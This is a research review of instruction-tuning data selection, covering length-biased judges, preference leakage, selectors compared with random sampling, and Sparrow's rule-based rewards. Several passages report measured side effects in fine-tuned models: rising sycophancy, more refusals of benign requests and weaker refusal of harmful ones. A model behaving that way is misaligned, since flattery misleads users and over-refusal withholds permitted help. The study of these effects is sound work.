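In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried a rule that requires no judgement, keeping the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They compared the resulting model with one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and one trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had scored highest in AlpaGasus. The AlpaGasus comparison best isolates the effect of the selection rule, because both sets contain 1,000 examples from Alpaca.

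The models were versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, tested on 1,030 prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on the longest answers beat both rivals, winning 46.3% of comparisons against LIMA and losing 28.3%. It also came out ahead when Google's PaLM-2 was the judge. In another comparison judged by GPT-4, the model trained on the 9,000 longest examples beat the one trained on the 9,000 that AlpaGasus had kept.

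The results were less consistent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with 805 prompts. A version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage of wins. The columns show results for three base models.

| Training set | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.74 | 3.42 | 3.90 |
| 1,000 with the highest ChatGPT scores | 2.69 | 4.91 | 4.87 |
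| LIMA | 2.74 | 6.76 | 5.64 |
| 1,000 longest | 3.16 | 7.13 | 4.80 |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 6.00 | 11.74 | 8.44 |

The lead over LIMA in the first column is about three more wins in 805, and with the 13-billion-parameter model LIMA was ahead. Rewriting the chosen answers made more difference than any of the selection rules. GPT-3.5 criticised each answer and then improved it, following a prompt that suggested adjusting the level of detail and adding bullet points.

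The advantage of choosing long examples also depended on the pool. In comparisons judged by PaLM-2, a model fine-tuned on the thousand longest Alpaca examples won 72.1% of the time and lost 9.9% against one fine-tuned on a random thousand. With Evol-Instruct, a pool of more complex instructions, the same comparison gave 39.7% wins and 31.2% losses. Zhao and colleagues think Evol-Instruct already has better answers, which would leave less room for any selection method to help.

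### Why a crude rule is a problem for the careful ones

The 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca hardly overlapped with the AlpaGasus selection. Most of them had received 3.5 from ChatGPT, well below the AlpaGasus threshold. A length rule cannot detect a false statement, so if it does as well on Alpaca as a grader looking for accuracy, this is not because long answers also tend to be accurate and both rules find the same examples.

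Two explanations remain. The trained model may benefit from something in long answers that the accuracy score misses, such as structure or detail. Or the evaluation may favor length itself, in which case a win reveals little about the quality of the training set. Under either explanation, beating the full Alpaca set does not show that the AlpaGasus filter worked because it selected accurate answers. The filter did beat random selection, but the reason is still unclear.

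Zhao and colleagues argue for the first explanation. They propose that long responses contain more information and are harder to fit, so the model has to learn how to answer instead of memorising the answers. They also note that LIMA's training examples are on average more than twice as long as theirs, yet the model trained on them was less preferred. Length alone is therefore not enough, and they say it remains uncertain which features of a training set matter.

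They ran several controls to show that their judges were not just favoring longer answers. In one, they prevented the rival models from ending an answer before the 150th token, which made the answers about as long as their own model's. GPT-4 and PaLM-2 still preferred their model. But a model forced to continue after it would have stopped is likely to produce padding, so this control puts the rivals at a disadvantage. A better control used prompts to adjust the length of the Mistral models' answers. The model trained on all of Alpaca then averaged 197 tokens and theirs averaged 184, and theirs still won.

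Human raters, told to ignore length, gave 425 judgements on answers to 100 prompts. They preferred the model trained on the longest answers to the one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time. This is the strongest evidence that people could see the gain. However, no human rater compared the length rule with LIMA or AlpaGasus, the comparisons that made the paper notable.

Zhao and colleagues call their checks conclusive, which seems too strong because the results look different without a judge. On multiple-choice tests of reasoning and knowledge, the thousand longest answers did no better than the AlpaGasus thousand, which were chosen by accuracy score. Each set raised the base model's average of 53.1% by about one point, while LIMA's hand-picked set raised it to 55.9%.

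### How much length can move a judge

Two months later, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much length could change scores on the benchmark. They prompted one version of GPT-4 to be concise, then to give as much detail as possible, and compared its answers with its own ordinary ones. Its win rate was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail, a difference of 41 points due entirely to the prompt.

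Their correction first fits the judge's choices with the formula

P(win) = logistic(M + φ · tanh(d/s) + I),

where logistic(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), M is the difference between the two models, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of d, and I allows for the difficulty of the instruction. The number φ is how strongly length affects the choice, and tanh flattens the effect for very large differences. Setting d to zero then estimates what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the GPT-4 model's range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking of models also came closer to Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98.

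Correcting win rates for length does not fully remove its effect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when the requested length changed. The correction also treats extra length as a distraction, although some questions need long answers.

### Selectors and evaluators with the same taste

When a selector and an evaluator both favor the same feature, selection makes that feature more common and so raises evaluation scores, whether or not the answers have improved. Length is only the easiest example. The invented filter described earlier raised the share of long answers from 30% to 35.4%. If a judge always chose a long answer over a short one and otherwise picked at random, a model trained on the filtered data would win 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original pool, even if filtering had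 changed only length. If the selector kept only long answers, the win rate would be 85%.

All four projects were exposed to this risk. In LIMA's filter experiment, the grading instructions rewarded the detail and lists that the filters had favoured. In AlpaGasus, one OpenAI model chose the examples and another judged the results, and both were instructed to consider accuracy. MoDS used a preference model to select examples and OpenAI's models to judge results. These models came from different sources but may reflect similar human tastes. The length rule was tested using judges known to favour longer answers. The human comparisons in three of the projects therefore deserve more weight than their small size suggests, although people share some of these tastes.

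The problem was common. In *Take the essence and discard the dross*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine selection methods and reported that eight were evaluated at least partly with GPT-4, and only one was evaluated entirely on tests with fixed answers.

The same model can also favor different answers depending on how it is asked to judge them. Zhao and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 seemed to favor long answers when comparing two responses, but gave the longest Alpaca answers mediocre scores when rating them one at a time for accuracy. Knowing whether two sets of judgments came from the same model is therefore not enough to tell whether they share a preference.

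*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later measured the bias directly, mainly for models that write training data. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students. They calculated bias as the percentage by which the win rate a judge gave its own student exceeded the average of that rate and a rival judge's rate for the same student. For example, if a judge gave its own student 60% and the rival gave that student 40%, the bias would be 20%, because 60 is 20% above the average of 50.

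For students based on Mistral-7B, the excess averaged 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini judged each other's students, and about zero for GPT-4o and LLaMA. The judges identified their own students' answers no better than chance, so the excess did not come from recognising them. Much of it came from presentation. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, the excess for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style while keeping the content.

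Another condition that Li and colleagues tested is closer to AlpaGasus. GPT-4o and Gemini chose the better of two existing answers instead of writing their own, and the student learned from these preference pairs. The excess was 5.2%, much smaller but still positive. In a further condition, older models such as GPT-3.5 judged students of newer models from the same company, and the excess was 2.8%. By analogy, the pairing of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in AlpaGasus probably inflated its results somewhat, but is unlikely to account for all of the advantage. The analogy is loose because Li and colleagues did not test supervised fine-tuning on examples that a judge had filtered.

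### Length as a routine check

Later work on selection checks the length of the chosen examples. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compares the examples chosen by several selectors and finds that average response length ranged from 115 to 317 tokens. Quality scores favoured long answers in the data Zeng and colleagues studied, but they don't always do so. *H-MSAE* (2026) describes DEITA, a widely used quality scorer, as sometimes preferring shorter examples, and limits how many examples can come from each length band.

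Some selectors for reasoning data keep the responses that are most probable under the model being trained. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) tested these selectors and found that the selected responses averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones 15,400. Yet longer responses had, if anything, higher average probability per token. The bias came from the length of the individual reasoning steps, so checking only total length would have led to the wrong diagnosis.

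The most direct control for length is to test a simple length-based rule alongside the more careful selection method. *MADS* (2026) compares its selected set with a random set whose instructions have the same distribution of lengths. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) tests selection by length on preference pairs used to train preference models. Keeping the longest tenth of the pairs beat random choice but fell well short of the paper's own selector, so length explained at most part of the gain in that case.

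## Automatic selectors compared with random choice, in test scores and in behaviour

A random sample takes almost no effort to draw, so a selector is useful only if it outperforms a random sample of the same size. AlpaGasus and selection of the thousand longest answers both did so on Alpaca, whose examples all came from a single source. Developers of widely used models often choose from millions of examples from many sources, and several groups have rerun published selectors on larger or more varied pools. These groups used supervised fine-tuning and relied mostly on tests with fixed answers, where scores depend less on a judge's preferences.

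### How often a selector beats a random sample

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six selectors that do not need a stronger model as a judge. Each selector chose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and another 10,000 from a pool of about 440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT from the WildChat collection. The researchers also drew five random sets of 10,000 from each pool. They fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B, on each set. The final score averages results on reasoning, school mathematics, coding, general knowledge and IFEval, a test of whether a response obeys instructions that a program can check.

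The table shows how many points each selector's average was above or below the mean of the five random draws.

| Selector | What it favours | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Llama 3, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat | Llama 3, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | Examples with training gradients similar to those of target examples | −2.6 | −2.2 | −5.3 | +0.2 |
| IFD | Answers that the question does little to predict | −3.0 | −4.3 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
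| SelectIT | Examples the model itself rates highly and confidently | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Cross-entropy | Examples the model finds improbable | −4.1 | −5.4 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| DiverseEvol | Examples far from those already chosen | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| ZIP | Examples that make the chosen set hard to compress | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 |

Nine of the 24 results are above the random mean, four of them by more than a point. Single random draws also vary by a point or two, so it helps to compare the selectors with the best and worst of the five random draws. A selector no better or worse than another random draw would beat all five about one time in six, or in four of the 24 cases, and lose to all five equally often. The selectors beat all five in five cases, about as many as expected by chance, and lost to all five in ten, many more than expected.

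Xia and colleagues also ran significance tests, and none showed a selector to be better than random choice. These tests are weak evidence because they pooled scores from different tasks. The scores range from about 30 to over 80, so a gain of one or two points would be hard to detect. The comparison also put some methods at a disadvantage. LESS is meant for a known target task, but here its target was 1,000 random examples from the pool. The researchers simplified DiverseEvol, whose original version would have needed over a terabyte of memory.

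*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) used smaller pools but varied the conditions more. It tested AlpaGasus scores, length, IFD and DEITA, which combines a quality score with a check that skips examples too similar to those already chosen. The four pools held 15,000 to 196,000 examples, from which the selectors chose up to 10,000. Across more than 60 configurations with the original LLaMA-7B, only DEITA beat random choice consistently, and only on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges the answers. A selector's ranking could also change with the number of examples chosen. On Dolly, the pool written by people, IFD was the best selector for 5,000 examples and the worst for 10,000.

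The best selection method also depended on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, random choice came last in every pool, but it was competitive on an average over seven tasks. Scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval, two common measures of instruction-following, had little or no correlation, and for the largest selections they tended to move in opposite directions. On a fourth benchmark, in which a model must recognise the more faithful of two responses, training on the whole pool beat every selector and every random sample.

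As a control, Diddee and Ippolito drew random samples only from examples that none of the selectors had chosen. Models trained on these samples did worse than the others in most evaluations. This suggests that the selectors' scores contain enough information to avoid some poor examples, but an ordinary random sample apparently contained enough good ones for models trained on it to do about as well as those trained on selected examples.

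Selection also costs money. Fine-tuning on all of Alpaca cost $15.60 in rented computing, whereas selecting a subset cost $33.80 with DEITA and $111.15 with IFD. Buying AlpaGasus scores from OpenAI cost $12.66, before any training.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar result from a more recent experiment. The researchers scored 62,562 reasoning examples for the structure of their reasoning and kept the top 15,607. They predicted in advance that this set would beat a random set of equal size by more than two points. The models trained on the selected and random sets scored 69.5 and 69.0, respectively, and a model trained on all the examples also scored 69.5.

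### Choosing examples that resemble the target task

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), some selectors clearly beat random choice. The researchers pooled the full datasets behind Tülu 2, an open instruction-following model, rather than the smaller, balanced mixture made from them. The pool held 5.8 million examples, 4.1 million of them from a single dataset, Open Orca. A plain random sample is therefore mostly Open Orca, so they also drew "balanced" samples with equal numbers from each source as far as supplies allowed.

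They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and averaged its scores on seven tests. Six have fixed answers, and the seventh, AlpacaEval, uses a model as judge. The selector chose a separate set of 10,000 examples for each test in the first two columns below, and one set for all seven tests in the third.

| Selector | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
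| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too costly | Not run |
| Similarity by NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Similarity by GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text, per token. Perplexity and IFD judge an example without knowing what the trained model is for, and they did worse than both kinds of random choice in every column. The other four selectors receive examples of the target task, and they beat balanced random choice in eight of ten comparisons. NV-Embed and GTR are separate models that turn a text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. RDS+, the most successful method, takes these numbers from a language model's own internal activity:

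1. The language model processes every example in the pool and every target example. For each token, it produces a hidden state, a list of numbers in its last layer.
2. The method averages the hidden states of each example. In a text of L tokens, token i has the weight i/(1 + 2 + … + L). Later tokens count for more because a hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the later ones reflect more of the example.
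3. It compares each pool example with each target example by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
4. The target examples take turns. Each adds the most similar pool example that it has not already picked, until the set is full.

To select data for several tasks at once, RDS+ scores each pool example for each task by its highest similarity to any of that task's target examples, then picks the highest-scoring example for each task in turn. When Ivison and colleagues instead averaged the scores over all tasks, the result fell from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarity scores were higher for mathematics problems than for chat prompts, so averaging would favour examples useful for mathematics.

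With only eight mathematics problems as targets, the model trained on 10,000 examples selected from the full pool scored 33.9 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 16.5 for balanced random choice. On MMLU the gain was only about two points. When examples were selected for all seven tests at once, RDS+ beat balanced random choice at every size from 10,000 to 2.5 million examples. With 326,000 examples it roughly matched training on the entire pool, and with more than a million it did better.

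The comparison is not quite even, because random choice uses no information about the tests. Ivison and colleagues therefore also tried target examples from outside the tests. With targets from Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts from crowdsourced chats, RDS+ still averaged 50.4 on the Tülu 2 pool, and they concluded that a good target set generalises to unseen tasks. Their results for the newer Tülu 3 data suggest otherwise. With the same targets, a Llama 3.1 model averaged 67.3, far below the 74.7 of balanced random choice. It scored higher than random choice on AlpacaEval (84.5 against 72.4), which tests the kind of task the target examples contained, but much lower on questions in several languages (49.4 against 68.8), which the target examples left out.

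Later work supports using target examples to guide selection. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports that this lowered test loss more than random selection did when about 8,000 examples were chosen. There was a small gain even when the pool and the target came from the same dataset, where a random sample should already be suitable. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) compares ways of measuring similarity and finds that a subset's distance from the target strongly predicts the trained model's performance when that distance is measured using training gradients.

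However, scoring the whole pool of 5.8 million examples takes about 190 times as much computing as training on 10,000 of them, and about six times as much as training on 326,000, according to the formula that Ivison and colleagues use. RDS+ was a better use of computing than training on more random data only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. A smaller scoring model would need less computing. Eight models trained on data chosen by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average score of 61.9, compared with 63.0 for data chosen by Llama 2 7B.

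Ivison and colleagues also compared these methods with human curation. The official Tülu 2 mixture, in which researchers had decided how much to take from each source, scored 49.5, between balanced random choice and RDS+. The official Tülu 3 mixture scored 73.3, below RDS+ (76.1) and slightly below random choice. These scores are weak evidence about human-preferred examples, because the curators set the proportions of whole datasets rather than picking the responses that people liked best. The curators also had aims that the seven tests do not measure. About 111,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tülu 3 mixture come from datasets about unsafe requests and other prompts that a model should not simply comply with. Selecting for the seven tests gives no reason to keep those examples, and Ivison and colleagues did not test safety.

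### Why gains shrink in a large pool

Choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 keeps the top 5%, while choosing the same number from 5.8 million keeps the top 0.17%. The selection's divergence from the pool, −log of the share kept, rises from 3.0 to 6.4. A selector whose score is slightly wrong can still choose reasonably when it keeps a large share, because most of the examples it keeps are ordinary. When it keeps only the extreme tail, it selects the examples whose scores the error raises most. With the larger pool, the average test score fell by almost four points for the highest-perplexity selector and almost three for IFD, but rose by four for RDS+.

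These selectors erred by drawing too much on particular sources. In the Tülu 2 pool, IFD strongly favoured ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations, and perplexity favoured FLAN, a collection of conventional language tasks. Favouring ShareGPT helped on AlpacaEval, where a model trained on 326,000 IFD-selected examples scored 57.4, against 43.2 for balanced random choice. The same model scored 17.0 on SQuAD, a reading test, against 87.9 for balanced random choice.

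IFD divides an answer's loss given the question by its loss without the question. A high ratio is supposed to mark a difficult instruction, because the question did little to help the model predict the answer. But Xia and colleagues found that short texts tend to have high perplexity whatever their difficulty, and that the instructions selected by IFD from OpenHermes averaged 42 tokens. Selection by cross-entropy tended to favour simple instructions with very long responses. Qwen2 scored 55.0 on school mathematics when trained on the examples selected by cross-entropy from OpenHermes, compared with between 81 and 84 when trained on random samples.

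A random sample avoids such gaps because it roughly keeps the pool's proportions. Xia and colleagues tested this idea by sorting OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and taking the highest scorers within each cluster. This raised the average in six of eight comparisons, by almost five points for cross-entropy with Llama 3, and they concluded that diversity matters more than quality. But all eight results with clustering were still below the mean of the random draws, so clustering reduced the harm from selecting by quality score without making the scores useful.

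The exception was choosing the longest examples from each cluster, which raised Llama 3's score above the random mean by 3.2 points with OpenHermes and 2.2 with WildChat. Qwen2 gained almost nothing with OpenHermes and lost 0.6 points with WildChat. No judge graded these tests, so a judge's bias towards long answers cannot explain Llama 3's gains. However, 10,000 long examples contain many more tokens than 10,000 random ones, and the extra training could have helped.

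In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five scores that favour examples a model finds difficult, using two models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, and found random choice consistently competitive and often best. They then measured coverage directly by grouping the training examples into clusters and comparing each cluster's share of the selected subset with its share of the full set. Accuracy was lower when these shares differed more, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Some of this correlation may arise because larger subsets both resemble the full set more closely and train better models.

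They also built a selector that ignores difficulty and picks one example from each of many clusters. On the three question sets, it did about as well as random choice, as expected if random samples work well because they cover the data broadly. On the Tülu 3 mixture, where a small random sample can miss whole kinds of task, it beat all the other methods at small sample sizes.

The quality of the pool must also matter. A good pool has fewer obvious mistakes than Alpaca for a filter to remove, so the filter's incidental biases determine a larger share of its selections.

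### Keeping only responses on which evaluators agree

Requiring strict agreement between several judges might avoid the weaknesses of a single score. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Less Data, Better Alignment* with a method called DMAPO. It uses preference fine-tuning instead of supervised fine-tuning, and trains on single responses labelled good or bad instead of preference pairs. The training method, KTO, makes the good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely.

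Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model to be improved, wrote four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3-8B graded each response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could deduct up to 0.15 points from each grade. A response counted as good if all three adjusted grades were at least 7, and as bad if all three were at most 4. The variance of the grades also had to be below 2.5. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 responses met these criteria, 951 as good and 920 as bad.

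| Training data for Mistral | Number of responses | MT-Bench, 1 to 10 | IFEval, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 7.41 | 52.7 |
| Random | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8 |
| Highest helpfulness grades | 1,871 | 7.18 | 53.2 |
| DMAPO | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3 |

DMAPO clearly beat the random control of the same size on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o graded, and on IFEval, where no model acts as judge. But KTO needs a good or bad label for every response, and most responses in the pool had grades near the middle. The random control therefore differs from DMAPO in how clear its labels are as well as in which responses it contains.

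Another control makes the MT-Bench result harder to interpret. Without the fourth grader, the method kept 2,043 responses and scored 7.24. Removing 172 of these supposedly raised the score to 7.50, and that gain of 0.26 is most of DMAPO's advantage over random choice. Yao and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds, and scores varied by only about 0.05, so variation between seeds does not explain the gain. But MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, and removing so few responses seems unlikely to have improved the score so much.

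Replacing Qwen with Llama or GPT-4o-mini as the judge, or rewording the instructions, changed between 15% and 29% of the selected responses but barely affected MT-Bench scores, which stayed between 7.45 and 7.48. Selecting by the criteria lowered the mathematics score from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness grader may have penalised long derivations, although other preference methods also lowered this score.

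The result was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DMAPO scored 7.80 on MT-Bench, just below the starting model's 7.85, and gained less than a point on IFEval. It lost less on MT-Bench than the other preference methods did, but there was no random control for Llama, so the evidence that the selection itself helps comes only from Mistral. Training Mistral to imitate its 951 selected good responses, through supervised fine-tuning, did not reproduce that benefit. The model scored 7.29, below its starting score.

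### Similar task scores, different behaviour

A selector that does no better than random choice on a test can still change how the model behaves. Zeng and colleagues tested this by holding almost everything except the selector fixed. Their pool had about 300,000 examples, including general instructions, mathematics, code, requests for advice and refusals of unsafe requests. Each run started from an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and used the same training recipe. They gave each selector the same number of tokens, rather than the same number of examples, so that selectors that preferred long answers would not get more training data.

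The loss-based selector kept examples that the model currently predicted badly. The quality-based selector kept examples that scored high for qualities such as clarity and completeness, and the diversity-based selector spread its choices across subjects. All three rescored the examples during training. Each selector kept 10% of the pool's tokens, and the figures below are averages over three seeds. The last row shows the quality-based selector with a penalty added.

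| Selector | Task score | Harmful requests refused, % | Benign requests refused, % | Average answer, tokens | Sycophancy errors, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 184 | 24.7 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 | 202 | 28.5 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 | 207 | 26.8 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 | 189 | 25.4 |
| Quality with penalty | 71.4 | 81.9 | 10.5 | 190 | 25.2 |

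Loss-based and quality-based selection scored within a point of each other on the task but differed by more than eight points in how often the resulting models refused harmful requests. Compared with random choice, the loss-based model refused fewer harmful requests and more benign ones. The quality-based model refused more of both, and its refusals of benign requests rose by half. Both models also became wordier and agreed more often with false premises or leading opinions.

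In this experiment, the selectors did beat random choice on the task score, by 1.5 to 3.7 points, contrary to what Xia and colleagues found. But the same three researchers warn in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) that selectors that do best in the current stage of training could slow learning in later stages and increase forgetting.

The behavioural evidence comes from one preprint on one 8-billion-parameter model, and some of the differences may be noise. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covered many combinations of model and dataset, three runs that differed only in their random seed were a median of 5 points apart in how often they complied with harmful requests, and in one case 26 points apart. If the Llama runs varied as much, the gaps of about four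 points between random choice and each of the other two selectors would be uncertain even after averaging. The eight-point gap between loss and quality would be less uncertain. Zeng and colleagues checked for seed noise, but in their main results they give its size only for the task score.

Their results also don't include scores for the model before fine-tuning, so they show how the selectors differ but not whether fine-tuning made the model more or less safe. This matters because fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can weaken refusal even when no selector is used. In the same study of refusal, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs on seven chat models, raising compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points.

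Zeng and colleagues argue that a task score cannot reveal these changes. In one small training step, the difference in behaviour between a selector's model and the random-choice model is approximately

−η J (g − g₀),

where η is the size of the step, g and g₀ are the average gradients of the examples chosen by the selector and at random, and J describes how each behaviour responds to a change in the model's weights. Two selectors can reduce the task loss equally while their gradients differ in a direction that affects refusal or sycophancy.

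The researchers labelled the examples for several attributes to find out where the changes came from. The table shows each attribute's share of the selected data divided by its share of the pool.

| Attribute | Loss | Quality | Diversity | Quality with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Signs of refusal | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Hedging | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
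| Agreement with the user's premise | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

This is an effect of selection reweighting the data, since no selector had a rule favouring agreement with users. For length and sycophancy, the selected data predict the model's behaviour well. The selector that kept the most long answers produced the wordiest model, and the one that kept the most answers agreeing with users produced the most sycophantic model.

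Zeng and colleagues' own figures for refusal contradict their claim that the mixture of attributes in the selected examples predicts the direction of the change in behaviour. Loss-based selection kept a higher proportion of refusals than the pool contained, yet the resulting model refused fewer harmful requests than the model trained on randomly chosen examples. This may be because the label records whether a response refuses, not whether the request deserved refusal. Extra examples of refusing harmless requests could make a model more cautious about those requests instead of harmful ones.

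Other evidence also suggests that models can learn sycophancy from the examples they are trained to imitate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how closely training examples align with a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. For Tülu 3, the supervised fine-tuning examples scored about as high as the preference data or higher. For OLMo 3, another open model, the preference data scored higher.

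Zeng and colleagues did not test selection by people. The closest method they tested was quality-based selection, which they describe as using an external judge, a reward model or a simple quality formula. Of these, only a reward model learns from people's choices. The results show that choosing examples by a selector's scores can change model behaviour that nobody meant to change, but they do not show whether human choice would change it more or less.

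### A penalty on changes in the mixture

The penalty in both tables aims to keep the gain in task score while leaving the mixture of attributes alone. The selector looks for the set of examples that maximises

total score + λ · coverage − ρ · (distance between the attribute shares in the set and in the pool)².

λ sets how much coverage matters, and ρ sets how much the mixture matters. When ρ is zero the mixture has no influence, and when ρ is very large the selected set's mixture has to match the pool's.

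Trying every possible set would take too long, so the selector adds one example at a time and adjusts the scores as it goes. Suppose that long answers make up 30% of the pool but 40% of the examples chosen so far. The excess is 0.1, so the selector subtracts 2 × ρ × 0.1, or 0.2ρ, from the next long answer's score. Short answers are equally under-represented, so it adds 0.2ρ to the next short answer's score. The selector can still choose a long answer, but that answer needs a higher initial score than before.

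With the penalty, the task score fell by only 0.2 points, and refusals of benign requests dropped from 14.4% to 10.5%. Answers were 17 tokens shorter on average, and sycophancy errors fell from 26.8% to 25.2%. Zeng and colleagues also tested parts of the penalty separately. Balancing only subjects reduced their measure of length drift from 12.3 to 10.8, while balancing only style reduced it to 4.4. The full penalty reduced it to 3.1. A selector can therefore cover every subject in the right proportions and still change how the model answers.

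They also combine all eight behaviours they measured into a single drift score, which divides each change by its ordinary variation between seeds. The published scores, from 0.13 to 0.42 at the 10% budget, do not fit this definition. A score of 0.42 would mean that all the changes together amounted to less than half the usual noise in a single behaviour. That is hard to reconcile with answers 18 tokens longer and almost four points more sycophancy, so the separate figures for each behaviour are a better guide.

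The penalty uses the pool's mixture as its standard, whether or not that mixture is good. If many of the pool's answers flatter the user, the penalty favours selections that keep that share. It also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 85.1% to 81.9%, undoing most of an increase that a developer might have wanted. A developer could replace the pool's shares in the formula with the shares they want, such as more refusals of harmful requests and fewer of benign ones. They would then have to label refusals by the kind of request and decide in advance how the model should behave.

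## Written rules in place of open preference: Sparrow, Constitutional AI and checklists

After deciding how a model should behave, a developer still needs a judge to apply that decision to particular responses. Sparrow, Constitutional AI and checklist feedback give the judge a written standard instead of asking only which response is better. They mostly concern comparison labels and rewards rather than examples for the model to imitate, but two of them also include an imitation stage. DeepMind fine-tuned Sparrow on responses that raters had preferred or had judged to break no rule, and Anthropic fine-tuned its model on answers that another model had revised according to written principles.

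### Sparrow: preference and rules as separate questions

Sparrow was a DeepMind chatbot that answered questions with the help of Google searches. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022) built it on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and wrote 23 short rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening".

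Raters did two separate tasks. In the preference task, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several continuations, with no rule to follow. In the rule task, they received one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then said whether it had.

The researchers trained a preference model on about 73,000 comparisons from the preference task and an earlier project. Raters could mark every option as bad, so a comparison no longer needed a winner. The training accounted for this by counting an imaginary response with a score of zero as an extra option. The researchers also trained a rule model, mostly on data from the rule task. It takes a conversation and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule.

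When Sparrow answered a user, it generated eight candidates and showed the one with the highest value of

σ(P − P̄) × (r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ)^(1/n).

P is the candidate's preference score, P̄ is the average preference score, and rᵢ is the estimated probability that the candidate follows rule i. σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so the first factor is the predicted probability that raters would prefer the candidate to a response with an average score.

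In this formula, breaking a rule lowers a response's score but does not rule it out. Suppose there are 20 rules, and a candidate has a 5% chance of following one of them and is certain to follow the rest. The rule factor is 0.05^(1/20), or 0.86. The candidate still beats a fully compliant response of average appeal if raters would prefer it to an average response more than 58% of the time. The reward for reinforcement learning also let a high preference score make up for a broken rule. It added the preference score to the average of the rule scores, after putting them on a common scale, and subtracted penalties for length and bad formatting.

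Glaese and colleagues compared several versions of the reward. Training on the preference score alone greatly increased how often raters preferred the model's responses to those of the starting model, but the model also broke more rules. Adding the rule score reduced the violations, as did adding conversations in which people or a model tried to provoke bad behaviour. These conversations changed the training prompts, not the standard for judging responses. With both changes, the model broke the fewest rules, and raters still clearly preferred it to the starting model. The researchers describe no model trained on the rule score alone, so the experiment cannot show how much less raters would have liked the responses of such a model.

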